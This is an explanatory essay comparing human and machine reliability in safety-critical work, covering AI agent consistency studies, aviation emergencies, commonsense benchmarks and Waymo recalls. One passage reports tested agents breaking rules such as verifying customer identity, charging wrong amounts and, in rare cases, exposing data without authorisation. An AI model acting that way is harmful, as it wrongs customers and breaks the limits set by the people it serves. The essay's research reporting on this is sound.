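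For a driverless car, stability matters more than strict repeatability. A camera never records the same pixels twice, even from a parked car, so the car hardly ever receives the same input again. Engineers can replay a recording and get the same decision every time without learning how the car would behave if the sun were slightly lower. Rueß and Burton mention a fatal crash in automated mode caused by a rare combination of a white truck, a bright sky, and the truck's height and angle. Each of these conditions is ordinary, which makes such a failure hard to foresee.

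### Measuring the reliability of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a customer database, to carry out a task in several steps. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent's average success rate hides most of what a safety engineer would want to know. The Princeton researchers tested agents built on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, using 165 general research tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks.

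Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. If p is the share of runs in which an agent completes a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04.

Consistency was low across all the models, and agents that could do a task often failed to do it again. An agent with an 80 percent chance of success on each independent attempt will almost certainly succeed at least once in five attempts, but has only a 33 percent chance of succeeding all five times. The first figure is relevant when a user can pick the best of several drafts, and the second when the task must be done correctly every day. The agents tended to take similar types of action in each run, but in a different order. Smaller models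 were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models find more ways to approach a task.

To test stability, the researchers reworded each task in five ways without changing its meaning. Some models did noticeably worse on the reworded tasks, although most coped well when the researchers made the agents' tools fail or changed the format of their data. A person who can do a job after the computer system crashes would rarely do worse because the request was phrased differently, so experience with people is a poor guide to where these agents will fail.

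The researchers measured predictability by asking each agent how confident it was after finishing a task. Recent models were much better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. But an agent that succeeds on 80 percent of tasks and always reports 80 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, even though its reports do not help users identify which tasks it got wrong. The ability to separate successes from failures generally improved on the airline tasks but not on the research tasks, where some of the newest models did worse. When an agent lacks this ability, a human reviewer has to check everything or pick cases at random.

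Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose much faster. The airline tasks showed moderate gains and the research tasks hardly any. The evidence is limited to two sets of tasks and one way of building the agent for each, and newer models have appeared since. Faulty tests can also make agents look less predictable than they are. In the original airline set, 24 of the 50 tasks contained errors, so an agent could be confident and right but still be marked wrong.

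Recent models broke fewer rules, such as the requirement to verify a customer's identity, and most violations were not severe. The most common was charging or refunding the wrong amount. But Rabanser and colleagues note that even infrequent severe violations, such as exposing data without authorisation, can do great harm.

The time horizons published by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, offer another view of reliability. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people need for them. A model's 50 percent horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Its 80 percent horizon is the length at which it succeeds four times in five. METR fits a curve equivalent to

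p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where p is the chance of success, t the human working time, h the 50 percent horizon, and k the steepness of the curve. The 80 percent horizon is then h divided by 4 to the power 1/k, so a model whose success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer has a large gap between the two.

In December 2025, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes, less than a tenth as long. METR has since revised its tasks and calculations, and later models have much longer 50 percent horizons, though METR's tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The 80 percent horizon has also been growing, and the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that it was doubling about every four months.

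An 80 percent success rate is far too low for flying an aircraft. If Claude Opus 4.5's success rate followed the same curve for very short tasks, it would reach 99 percent only on tasks of about seven seconds or less. This is an extrapolation, and the model may do better on such tasks in practice.

Horizons also do not measure repeatability. A success rate of 80 percent could mean that a model always completes the same four tasks out of five, or that it has an 80 percent chance on each. Users could learn which tasks to keep for themselves only in the first case.

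### What safety certification needs

According to Rueß and Burton, traditional safety engineering relies on a human fallback, deterministic behaviour that makes a system testable, and a well-defined operating environment. They argue that AI systems undermine all three. Established standards, such as DO-178C for aircraft software and ISO 26262 for cars, therefore do not readily apply to AI systems.

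Repeatability is valuable for testing. If a driverless car brakes for a shadow in a simulation, engineers can rerun it, find the cause, change the software and check that the fault has gone. If a system is not repeatable, it may pass a test by luck. A system that fails a given scenario one time in ten has a 59 percent chance of passing it five times in a row.

Passing one scenario, however often, does not show that a system will pass a different one. If a system passes n independent tests, testers can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n, but only if they drew the tests at random from the cases the system will meet. Passing 3,000 such tests would support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. Running a single test 3,000 times on a perfectly repeatable system gives no more evidence than running it once.

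Rabanser and colleagues cite the American aviation regulator's target of no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Showing that a system meets this target by testing alone would take about 3 billion hours without such an error. Engineers instead combine tests with an analysis of how the system works and how its parts can fail. That analysis is much harder when the key component is a neural network whose workings nobody can interpret. Car makers have tried to collect every kind of driving scenario, but Rueß and Burton point out that nobody knows how to tell when enough scenarios have been collected.

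A car must also be predictable to the people around it. ISO 26262 rates a hazard partly by whether a driver could react in time to avoid harm, a test that doesn't apply to a car without a driver. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes assessing how well pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers can anticipate the car's next move before they have to commit to their own. This requires studies with human observers, since a pedestrian who expects the car to yield may step out even if the car has the right of way. The car doesn't have to drive like an average person to be predictable.

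Shinde and colleagues also want makers to show that the car's fallback works in particular scenes, not just in principle. A car designed to pull over when its main system fails cannot do so if the hard shoulder is blocked. Their measures are proposals for standards bodies to consider. A car could score well on them but still misjudge an unusual obstacle.

Another approach is to accept that the network is unpredictable and limit what it can do. Rueß and Burton describe a design in which conventional software checks each action the AI proposes and switches to a simpler, well-understood controller if the action would break a safety rule. Engineers can test this monitor and the backup controller by established methods. This makes the car's worst behaviour easier to foresee, even if its ordinary decisions remain hard to predict, but only in situations the monitor can recognise and its rules cover.

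## Adapting to situations nobody planned for

Engineers can only write safety rules for situations that someone has foreseen. When an aircraft or a car gets into an unforeseen one, whoever controls it has to work out a new procedure, sometimes within minutes. In the 1951 Fitts list, improvisation is one of the things people do better than machines, and de Winter and Hancock did not count it among those where the advantage had since moved to machines. In 2026, however, AI models rapidly became better at learning the rules of unfamiliar games, which takes some of the same abilities as improvising.

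### Routine and adaptive experts

Many experts cannot improvise. *Two Courses of Expertise* (Hatano and Inagaki, 1984) distinguishes routine experts from adaptive ones. Routine experts work quickly, accurately and almost automatically, but only while their materials and conditions stay the same. For example, an amateur gardener may grow African violets successfully year after year in a greenhouse that regulates its own temperature and humidity, without learning what the plants need.

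Adaptive experts also understand why their procedure works. An experienced farmer has a mental model of how crops respond to their surroundings and can use it to predict what will happen in new conditions. When unusual weather or a plant disease arrives, the farmer can change the procedure or invent another. Someone without such a model can only make small adjustments or proceed by trial and error.

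Hatano and Inagaki suggested that people are more likely to become adaptive experts if their work varies naturally, if they can experiment without much at stake, and if those around them value understanding more than speed. They offered this as speculation, with little evidence. In one of their experiments, in which students translated a letter from English into Japanese, those who expected an evaluation looked up more words but did less with the passages that required inference.

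Hatano and Inagaki noticed that their theory has an awkward consequence for automation. Technology that makes work more uniform also removes the variation people learn from. A pilot whose autopilot corrects every disturbance is in much the same position as the gardener. Simulators can make up for some of this, because pilots can try things in them that would be reckless in the air.

### Two crews in trouble

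To adapt in an emergency, someone has to notice that the current plan no longer fits, reassess the situation, devise a procedure that suits it, and check whether the procedure is working.

In July 1989, the tail engine of United Airlines flight 232, a three-engine DC-10, broke apart on the way from Denver to Chicago. Fragments cut the pipes of all three hydraulic systems, which moved the surfaces that steer the aircraft. Neither the manufacturer nor the airline had a procedure for this, because engineers had considered the loss of all three systems practically impossible.

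The crew began with the checklist for a failed engine. They realised it did not cover their problem when the aircraft kept rolling right although the first officer was steering fully left. The gauges showed no hydraulic pressure, so the cockpit controls no longer moved anything on the wings or tail. Only the two remaining engines could still change the flight path.

The captain reduced power on the left engine and increased it on the right, and the low wing came up. Dennis Fitch, an off-duty DC-10 instructor travelling as a passenger, then worked the throttles while the others handled the rest of the emergency. He and the crew learned from how the aircraft responded to each change. The response came late, and the nose kept rising and falling about once a minute, so Fitch had to correct each swing before it developed. After 44 minutes, they reached the runway at Sioux City much too fast, and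 a wing dropped just before touchdown. The aircraft broke up, but 184 of the 296 people on board survived.

Fitch later said he had tried steering with the engines alone in a simulator after reading about an earlier crash. The crew's improvisation therefore drew partly on an experiment he had done when nothing was at stake, as Hatano and Inagaki's theory would predict.

When the speed sensors on Air France flight 447 iced over and the autopilot disconnected, the two co-pilots saw that they had lost their speed readings, but they never correctly understood what the aircraft was doing. One of them pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, slowed down and stalled, meaning that its wings no longer produced enough lift. The speed readings were valid again within about a minute, but nobody on the flight deck identified the stall.

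The aircraft also gave the pilots misleading feedback. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed became so low that the computer rejected it as invalid. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed rose and the warning started again. A pilot judging his actions by the warning could have concluded that he was making things worse. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

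The crew may have lacked knowledge and experience, as Cummings argues, but they did not have to invent a response, because a procedure for unreliable airspeed already existed. The procedure is basically to hold a known nose angle and engine power. A crew can therefore fail to adapt to a situation that somebody planned for if they do not recognise it. We also cannot tell from the two flights which crew was better at adapting, because the United crew had ten times as long, flew in daylight and had a fault that was easier to identify.

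### Malfunctions that never become accidents

French investigators examined 13 earlier flights on which similar aircraft had lost their airspeed readings at cruising altitude. All 13 flights continued safely, and hardly anyone outside the industry has heard of them.

Crews routinely deal with lesser faults. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a NASA report by Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019), cites an estimate that 20 percent of flights have a malfunction that requires the crew to intervene. The estimate comes from a working group on cockpit automation, and NASA did not measure it independently. In most of these cases, the crew recovers smoothly.

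Accident statistics leave out flights that people kept safe by adapting, because a flight that ends normally has no accident to investigate. Pilots and controllers also rarely report their successful adjustments, since they regard coping with disturbances as part of the job. Accident analyses implicate human error in up to 80 percent of cases. That figure does not count the accidents pilots prevent, though some people have used it to argue for removing pilots. Holbrook and colleagues compare relying on accident data alone to a mistake that the statistician Abraham Wald corrected in the Second World War. Planners wanted to add armour where returning aircraft had bullet holes, until Wald pointed out that aircraft hit elsewhere had not come back.

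The 20 percent figure is not enough to justify keeping pilots either, because that depends on how many malfunctions would be dangerous if nobody handled them well. Holbrook and colleagues put the chance of a fatal accident on a passenger jet flight at 2 in 10 million. A million flights would then have about 200,000 malfunctions and 0.2 fatal accidents. Suppose an automatic system flew without pilots and handled 99.99 percent of the malfunctions, failing on 20. If every failure were fatal, there would be about 100 times as many fatal accidents as now. If only 1 in 1,000 were fatal, the failures would add 0.02 fatal accidents.

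Holbrook's team also interviewed pilots and tower controllers and searched flight records for signs of successful adjustment. On one flight, the crew reset the selected speed early enough to avoid flying too fast at 1,000 feet. The records show that crews act ahead of trouble, but it is hard to tell why without an interview. An earlier analysis of more than 10 million flights found that only 12.4 percent kept fully to the published path and heights on arrival. Some of the others may have been avoiding storms or just flying imprecisely.

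Famous rescues can make human crews seem better at adapting to unplanned situations than they are. People remember United flight 232 and the landing on the Hudson because so many passengers survived. Four years before flight 232, a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 also lost all its hydraulic systems, along with much of its tail fin, and its crew also tried to steer with the engines. It flew for about half an hour before hitting a mountain, and 520 of the 524 people on board died. After the United crash, American investigators had other pilots attempt the landing in a simulator. The investigators concluded that reaching the runway safely was largely a matter of chance and that training could not make it reliable.

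People also label a pilot's departure from procedure by its outcome, calling it improvisation if the plane lands safely and an error if it crashes. Holbrook and colleagues found that existing classifications of pilots' behaviour make this mistake, treating an action as good or bad according to how the flight ended. To measure how well people improvise, researchers would need to collect every case in which a crew departed from procedure, whatever the result.

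### Why learned behaviour fails outside its training

A machine controller follows a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each situation. If it learned the policy from past cases, those cases constrain what it does in similar situations but may leave its behaviour elsewhere almost arbitrary. Suppose a car has learned to brake only on dry roads, where it needs about 16 metres to stop from 15 metres per second. On ice with a seventh of the grip, it needs about 115 metres. A policy that starts braking 25 metres from an obstacle would always have stopped the car in time during training, but on the ice the car would hit the obstacle.

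A system's own mistakes can also put it in situations its training did not cover. Suppose a system has learned by copying a careful driver and makes a wrong move in 1 of every 1,000 steps. After a wrong move, the car may be in a position the driver never got into, such as halfway across a lane marking at a bad angle, so the system has no examples of how to recover. With an error rate of ε, a system that keeps making wrong moves after the first one makes about εT²/2 of them in T steps, compared with εT if it recovered immediately. For 100 steps, that is about 5 instead of 0.1. Engineers therefore include recoveries from mistakes in the training data, but they have to think of the mistakes or generate them in simulation.

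*From Abstraction to Reality* (Noorani, Serlin and colleagues, 2025) divides the gap between simulation and reality into three parts. A robot may misread a road sign whose colour has changed, fail to find a way round an unexpected barrier, or lose its footing in mud after running smoothly on a simulated floor. The paper describes a programme of DARPA, the American defence research agency, that aims to give machines adaptive expertise like that of an experienced firefighter. The programme's working hypothesis is that a machine will adapt faster if it trains in many crude simulations rather than one very realistic one. This resembles Hatano and Inagaki's idea that people learn from variation, but the paper sets out a plan and has no results yet to confirm the hypothesis.

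Better learning may not be enough. Sifakis (2018), in *Autonomous Systems*, breaks autonomy into five functions: perceiving the surroundings, keeping a model of them up to date, choosing goals, planning, and adapting the other functions through learning and reasoning. Choosing goals is easy to overlook, but the crew of flight 232 had to give up on a normal landing and aim for one that some people would survive. Sifakis argued that machine learning could provide only a small part of what these functions require, though he was writing before language models could plan or keep track of a changing situation.

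### Learning on the spot

A language model can use new information without any change to its parameters, because its output depends on everything in its input. This is called in-context learning. For example, if the input records that a red tile has twice blocked the player's path in a game, the model can avoid red tiles from then on. In-context learning suits emergencies because it works immediately and leaves the model's older skills intact. However, a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and it loses what it has learned when the session ends unless the surrounding software saves it.

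Continued training, by contrast, changes the parameters and can last indefinitely. It can also cause catastrophic forgetting, because the same parameters serve many tasks. Suppose a car starts to brake at k times some standard distance, and its software calculates

k = a + b × s

where s is 1 on snow and 0 on dry roads. The right value of k is 1 on dry roads and 3 on snow. Training on dry roads has left the software with a = 1 and b = 0. Engineers now train it on snow alone. The usual method changes a and b by equal amounts, because on snow they affect k equally, and it stops when they add up to 3, at a = 2 and b = 1. The car now brakes correctly on snow, but on dry roads it brakes twice as early as it should. The values a = 1 and b = 2 would have been right for both, but the snow examples gave no reason to prefer them.

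A real network has billions of such parameters, so engineers usually have to run tests to find out which old skills new training has damaged. That makes continued training a poor way to adapt during an emergency. A driverless car can send its recordings to engineers, who retrain the software and test it before the next release, but this only helps cars that meet the same problem later.

### Learning the rules of unfamiliar games

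ARC-AGI-3 is a demanding test of learning on the spot, made up of abstract, turn-based games that come without instructions (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026). A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach it. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, reports that people can solve all of the games. It tried them on about 500 members of the public who were not selected for skill at puzzles.

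The best AI model scored 0.50 percent when the test came out in March 2026. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 percent. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 percent depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and determines what the model can remember between moves. The news site EconoTimes still reported both scores at the end of October.

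ARC Prize uses a Standard harness that is the same for every company's models. It shows the model everything needed to solve the game, but the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long sessions so that the model can build on earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for different amounts of reasoning:

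| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better at the lowest setting with the Provider Adapter than at the highest setting without it. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI reported a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose scores tripled when it could retain its reasoning and condense its history. Strands Agents says its own harness raised Claude Opus 5's score to 99.95 percent, though the company ran the test itself and has a product to sell.

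TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against comparing Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the Standard harness. The warning is right, but the title overstates the harness's role. The Provider Adapter lets the model remember how it reached its conclusions, as the human players could, but doesn't supply the rules of any game. The Standard score is better for comparing models, while the Provider Adapter score is a better guide to what a complete system can do.

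Astra's behaviour also resembles the steps of adaptation. In another setup, where it could write and run programs, it played a maze game with guards and moving patrols. It first wrote a program to find its way through the maze, then added others when it met guards and patrols, and used another to check its predictions against what happened. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer moves than the typical successful human player on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep separating people from machines. But the human players were ordinary members of the public, so the result does not show that Astra adapts better than an expert would.

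### From games to emergencies

The games are deterministic, so the same move in the same position always has the same effect, and ARC Prize stresses that they lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. Nothing in them changes until the player moves. On flight 232, the aircraft kept moving while the crew thought, and the effect of a throttle change depended on where the nose was in its swing. The crew lost height with each experiment and could not regain it. An agent can try an action in a game just to see what it does, but in an emergency it first has to judge whether the risk of trying is acceptable.

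Robot tests provide better evidence about the physical part of the problem than about the time limit or the danger. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports scores from RoboDojo, a test in which a model controls a simulated two-armed robot. Astra had almost completed ARC-AGI-3 but scored only 29.8 percent on RoboDojo, so skill at unfamiliar games evidently does not guarantee skill with robot arms. Such low scores may not last long, since Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent in November 2026, while its predecessor, released in September, had scored 27.6 percent.

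Anthropic also says, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, that Fable 5.2 can control physical robots on tasks it was never explicitly trained for. Its demonstrations include solving a puzzle cube and unscrewing a bottle cap. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 percent success rate. A robot that drops a bottle cap or puts a part in the wrong tray can usually try again. DARPA's planned competition is a little closer to an emergency because it gives robots an hour to learn an unfamiliar place, but that is still longer than either crew had.

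Once people have found a workable procedure, a machine may carry it out better than they can. After the crash of flight 232, NASA engineers wrote software that steers an aircraft by engine thrust alone, and in 1995 it landed an MD-11, the successor to the DC-10. Total loss of hydraulics was then a situation that people had planned for. Each such program reduces the number of emergencies that need a human improviser, which supports the case for replacement. But in an emergency that no one has thought of yet, a machine would have to find the procedure itself.

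The ability to adapt to unplanned situations matters more when a machine cannot safely stop. A driverless car that cannot interpret a junction can often pull over and get help from a person. An airliner over the Atlantic has to keep flying, so the crew or the automation on board must work out what to do before the aircraft loses too much altitude.

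## Knowledge of the wider world

People inventing a procedure in an emergency usually need facts that no manual for the task contains. Debates about machines and common sense often treat three kinds of these facts as one: general knowledge, facts about the present situation, and what matters to the people involved. Suppose a doctor is choosing an antibiotic for a violinist with a serious infection, and the most effective drug sometimes damages hearing. The doctor knows from general knowledge that musicians need to hear well. That this patient is a musician is a fact about the present situation, and a program cannot use it if nobody has entered it. How much risk to her hearing she would accept for a faster recovery depends on what matters to her.

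General knowledge, facts about the situation and knowledge of what matters to the people involved are separate, and a machine can have one without the others. A language model trained on thousands of medical articles may still have no information about a patient's job. More training may supply general knowledge, but a missing fact about the situation has to come from a sensor, a message or a question, and someone usually has to ask the patient what matters to her.

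### McCarthy's criticism of MYCIN

The computer scientist John McCarthy had argued since 1958 that programs need common sense. McCarthy (1984), in *SOME EXPERT SYSTEM NEED COMMON SENSE*, used MYCIN, a program for diagnosing infections, as his example. He did not dispute that it matched specialists when used as intended.

McCarthy noted that MYCIN's rules covered bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death. Even patients were barely represented. MYCIN asked for a patient's name, age and sex but never compared one patient with another, which would have made it hard to modify the program to learn from its cases.

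If a user reported cholera bacteria in the patient's intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of fluid loss first. In *COMMON SENSE KNOWLEDGE*, another part of the same lecture, McCarthy traced this kind of failure to the way programs of the time represented an event by the new situation it produced. This did not work for two processes going on at once, such as a drug killing bacteria while the patient loses fluid. MYCIN also could not estimate when a patient would be ready to go home or predict what would happen if the doctor gave penicillin.

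The lecture includes examples of all three kinds of context. The first is general medical knowledge, such as the fact that untreated cholera can kill within days. The second is facts about the situation, such as that a Dr Smith, who specialises in tropical medicine, is available to help. The third is what matters to the patient. McCarthy thought that an advanced MYCIN might need to know that a patient will refuse a bad-tasting medicine unless convinced it is necessary.

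Adding rules would not easily have closed these gaps, because a rule stores a fact as a step in one procedure. People know that colliding objects often make a noise, and they use this knowledge to make a noise, avoid making one or explain one they have heard. They can also work out that a dog will bark if an intruder steps on the gravel. A rule-based program would need a separate rule for each of these uses.

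McCarthy concluded that MYCIN did reasonably well without common sense as long as its user had some and understood the program's limits. A doctor would know that the diarrhoea needed treatment too. The program chose the drug and the doctor supplied the common sense, which is a simple form of complementarity. Specialists disagreed about whether this arrangement was enough. Some would have let doctors buy the program if somebody kept its medical knowledge current, while others considered it barely usable outside experiments because it did not recognise its own limitations.

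### The broken leg

Meehl found that formulas usually matched or beat experts, but he also described the best-known case for overruling a formula. *Paul Meehl*, an encyclopedia article about the psychologist, presents it as a formula that gives someone a 90 percent chance of going to the cinema. An observer who knows that the person has recently broken his leg should ignore the formula.

The override is sound because the observer is certain of the fact and its effect is obviously large. The observer combines a fact about the situation with general knowledge about legs and cinemas. Adding a "broken leg" variable to the formula would help less than it seems to. If one person in 500 has a broken leg, 1,000 past cases would include about two, too few to estimate the effect. No one could list every equally rare fact that could keep someone at home, either.

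The broken-leg example justifies overriding a statistical prediction only when somebody knows a specific, decisive fact. Some critics of statistics wanted it to support much more. Meehl's book quotes the psychologist Gordon Allport, who denied that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80 percent chance of reoffending just because 80 percent of such delinquents do. If we accepted this objection, every case would be an exception.

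Suppose the formula predicts that all of 1,000 people will go to the cinema. Ten have broken legs and stay at home, and 90 percent of the other 990 go, so the formula is right 891 times. An observer who overrides it only for the broken legs is right 901 times. If the observer also overrides it for 50 other people on mistaken grounds, perhaps because they looked tired, those overrides correct 5 predictions and spoil 45, which lowers the total to 861. With these numbers, 13 mistaken overrides would cancel the benefit of spotting all ten broken legs.

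### Common sense and brittleness

McCarthy called expert systems brittle because they were hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually did not recognise their own limitations. Brachman and Levesque's *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* explains brittleness by what happens when a routine breaks down. It defines common sense as the ability to use everyday knowledge from experience effectively for ordinary, practical goals. Most of what people do is routine and needs little thought. When something unusual interrupts the routine, people first use common sense, which quickly suggests an explanation or a next step from past experience. They turn to slower analysis only if that fails.

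On this account, a system with only expertise keeps applying its routine where the routine no longer fits, or it produces no answer.

Brachman and Levesque doubt that more facts would solve the problem. Cyc, a project that has spent decades entering commonsense facts by hand, had millions of them by 2019 and more than 1,100 reasoning modules to combine them. But it waited for a user to ask a question. A person told to "use a little common sense" is expected to notice unprompted that a fact is relevant and to act on it in time. Brachman and Levesque conclude that nobody should deploy an autonomous system that lacks common sense.

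Their evidence consists of examples of strange failures, which show that the systems are brittle but not how often brittleness causes harm. Waymo's low crash rate also counts against a strict reading of their conclusion. A car can be safer than the average driver without human-like common sense if the situations that require it are rare enough, or if stopping is usually a safe response to them.

### Tests of everyday and physical reasoning

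Since McCarthy's lecture, machines have improved most in general knowledge. Cholera appears many times in the training text of a current language model, and the model would normally recommend replacing fluids. The common sense of such models is harder to measure because the tests have serious flaws.

In HellaSwag, a widely used test from 2019, a model chooses the most sensible continuation of a short description of an everyday event. People score 95.6 percent, and GPT-4 scored 95.3 percent in 2023. In *What the HellaSwag?*, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) found typing errors, misleading questions and items with more than one good answer in the test. When they replaced the descriptions with meaningless text, more than 65 percent of the models' choices stayed the same. The models must often have been choosing by the wording of the answers, so a high score is weak evidence that they understood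 the events.

SimpleBench, a set of just over 200 questions, is designed to catch models that calculate without picturing the scene. One question describes someone dropping ice cubes into a hot frying pan over several minutes and gives enough numbers for an arithmetic problem, but the arithmetic is irrelevant because the cubes melt. Nine people averaged 83.7 percent on the test. OpenAI's o1-preview scored about 42 percent in 2024 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro about 76 percent in November 2025, and stronger models have appeared since. Nine people are too few for a precise human baseline, and trick questions partly measure alertness to tricks.

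In February 2026, the AI company Opper asked 53 models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away in order to wash a car. Only 11 said to drive when asked once, and only five did so in all ten repetitions. The models surely had the information that a car has to be at the car wash, but they failed to apply it. Brachman and Levesque draw this distinction between having facts and using them. People did not do especially well either, as 71.5 percent of the 10,000 who answered the same question online chose to drive.

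Vision models had a larger deficit in physical reasoning. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes and colleagues, 2025) tests them on simulated videos in which objects either behave normally or do something impossible, such as vanishing behind a screen. People were almost always right, while most models did no better than guessing. A model that samples only some of a video's frames may miss the impossible event, so part of the failure could be due to perception. Results like these also become outdated quickly, as the RoboDojo scores did.

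All of these tests supply the relevant facts in the question or the video, so they measure general knowledge and its use. They cannot show whether a machine would detect that a fact is missing, or whether it would give the right weight to the interests of the people involved.

### Driverless cars in unusual scenes

Driving often depends on facts outside the question. Recall filings and investigations describe what Waymo's cars did in several scenes of this kind in 2025 and 2026:

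| Scene | Date | What the cars did | Vehicles recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus letting children on or off | From September 2025 | Slowed or stopped, then drove past the bus | 3,067 |
| Traffic lights without power | 20 December 2025 | Crossed over 7,000 dark signals, but some cars waited in the road for confirmation | Software update only |
| Flooded road | 20 April 2026 | Detected the water, slowed down and kept going | 3,791 |
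| Freeway construction zone | April and May 2026 | Entered closed areas 13 times | 3,871 |
| Officer directing traffic | 8 May 2026 | Stopped, then moved off and collided with a vehicle | 4,488 |
| Closed freeway lane | October and November 2026 | Entered closed lanes | 4,488 |

Waymo writes its own recall filings, and they describe what the cars did more fully than why they did it. Deciding which kind of knowledge was missing is therefore partly interpretation.

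#### School buses

Drivers in Texas, as elsewhere in the United States, generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, explains how Waymo's cars came to break this rule. The cars were also designed not to obstruct buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. Some cars then stopped for a school bus, calculated that they might be in its way and drove on. The police issued 12 citations, and there were no collisions.

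The cars had detected the bus and had a rule to stop for it, but they gave their rules the wrong priority. A driver who understands that the stop protects children would not drive on to make room for a bus that is waiting for those children. The fault can be described as a failure to understand what matters, but Waymo corrected it by changing the priority, without giving the cars any concept of a child's safety.

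On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after Waymo had installed it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March.

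At least one later case had a different cause. In Austin on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up children. It prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly replied "No", and the car drove past. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from federal accident investigators at the NTSB, also reports that five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them while the Waymo was still waiting.

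Here the software followed a suitable rule and identified the fact it needed, but a person gave it the wrong answer. The other drivers presumably knew why traffic stops for school buses but drove past anyway. Understanding what matters to children makes people safer only if they pay attention and act on that understanding.

In the incident that first prompted NHTSA to investigate, the car approached from a side street on the right of a school bus, according to a letter from the agency. If the stop arms were on the driver's side, as they were on the bus in Austin, the car may not have had a clear view of them. An experienced driver could still infer from the halted bus that children might step out.

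#### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo's cars had a suitable rule for the power failure of 20 December 2025, which was to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that cars froze and caused traffic jams, although the company said its fleet had handled 7,000 dark signals successfully. In a statement quoted by Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, Waymo said that a spike in requests had created a backlog that delayed replies.

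The cars lacked information about the wider situation. One broken traffic light calls for caution, but when a whole district loses power, a driver can see the unlit windows or hear the news and stop treating each junction as a separate problem. Waymo responded by updating its fleet to give the cars more context about regional power failures, according to Smart Cities Dive. The Stanford CIS commentary describes another gap. Some robotaxis were blocking others, and clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

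#### Floods and closed roads

The flooded road is an almost pure case of an unsuitable rule. The road, in San Antonio, Texas, had a 40 mph limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and proceeded at reduced speed. Slowing down and driving on is sensible for a puddle but can be disastrous in a flood. As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict where and when its cars operate. This reduces the danger but does not improve the car's ability to assess water.

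The construction zone incidents involved more than one gap. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six cases in Phoenix in which cars drove past ramp closure signs and entered zones that road authorities had planned in advance. Waymo could have sent the cars this situational information beforehand, and part of its remedy was to do so more reliably. On a single day in the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo says the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

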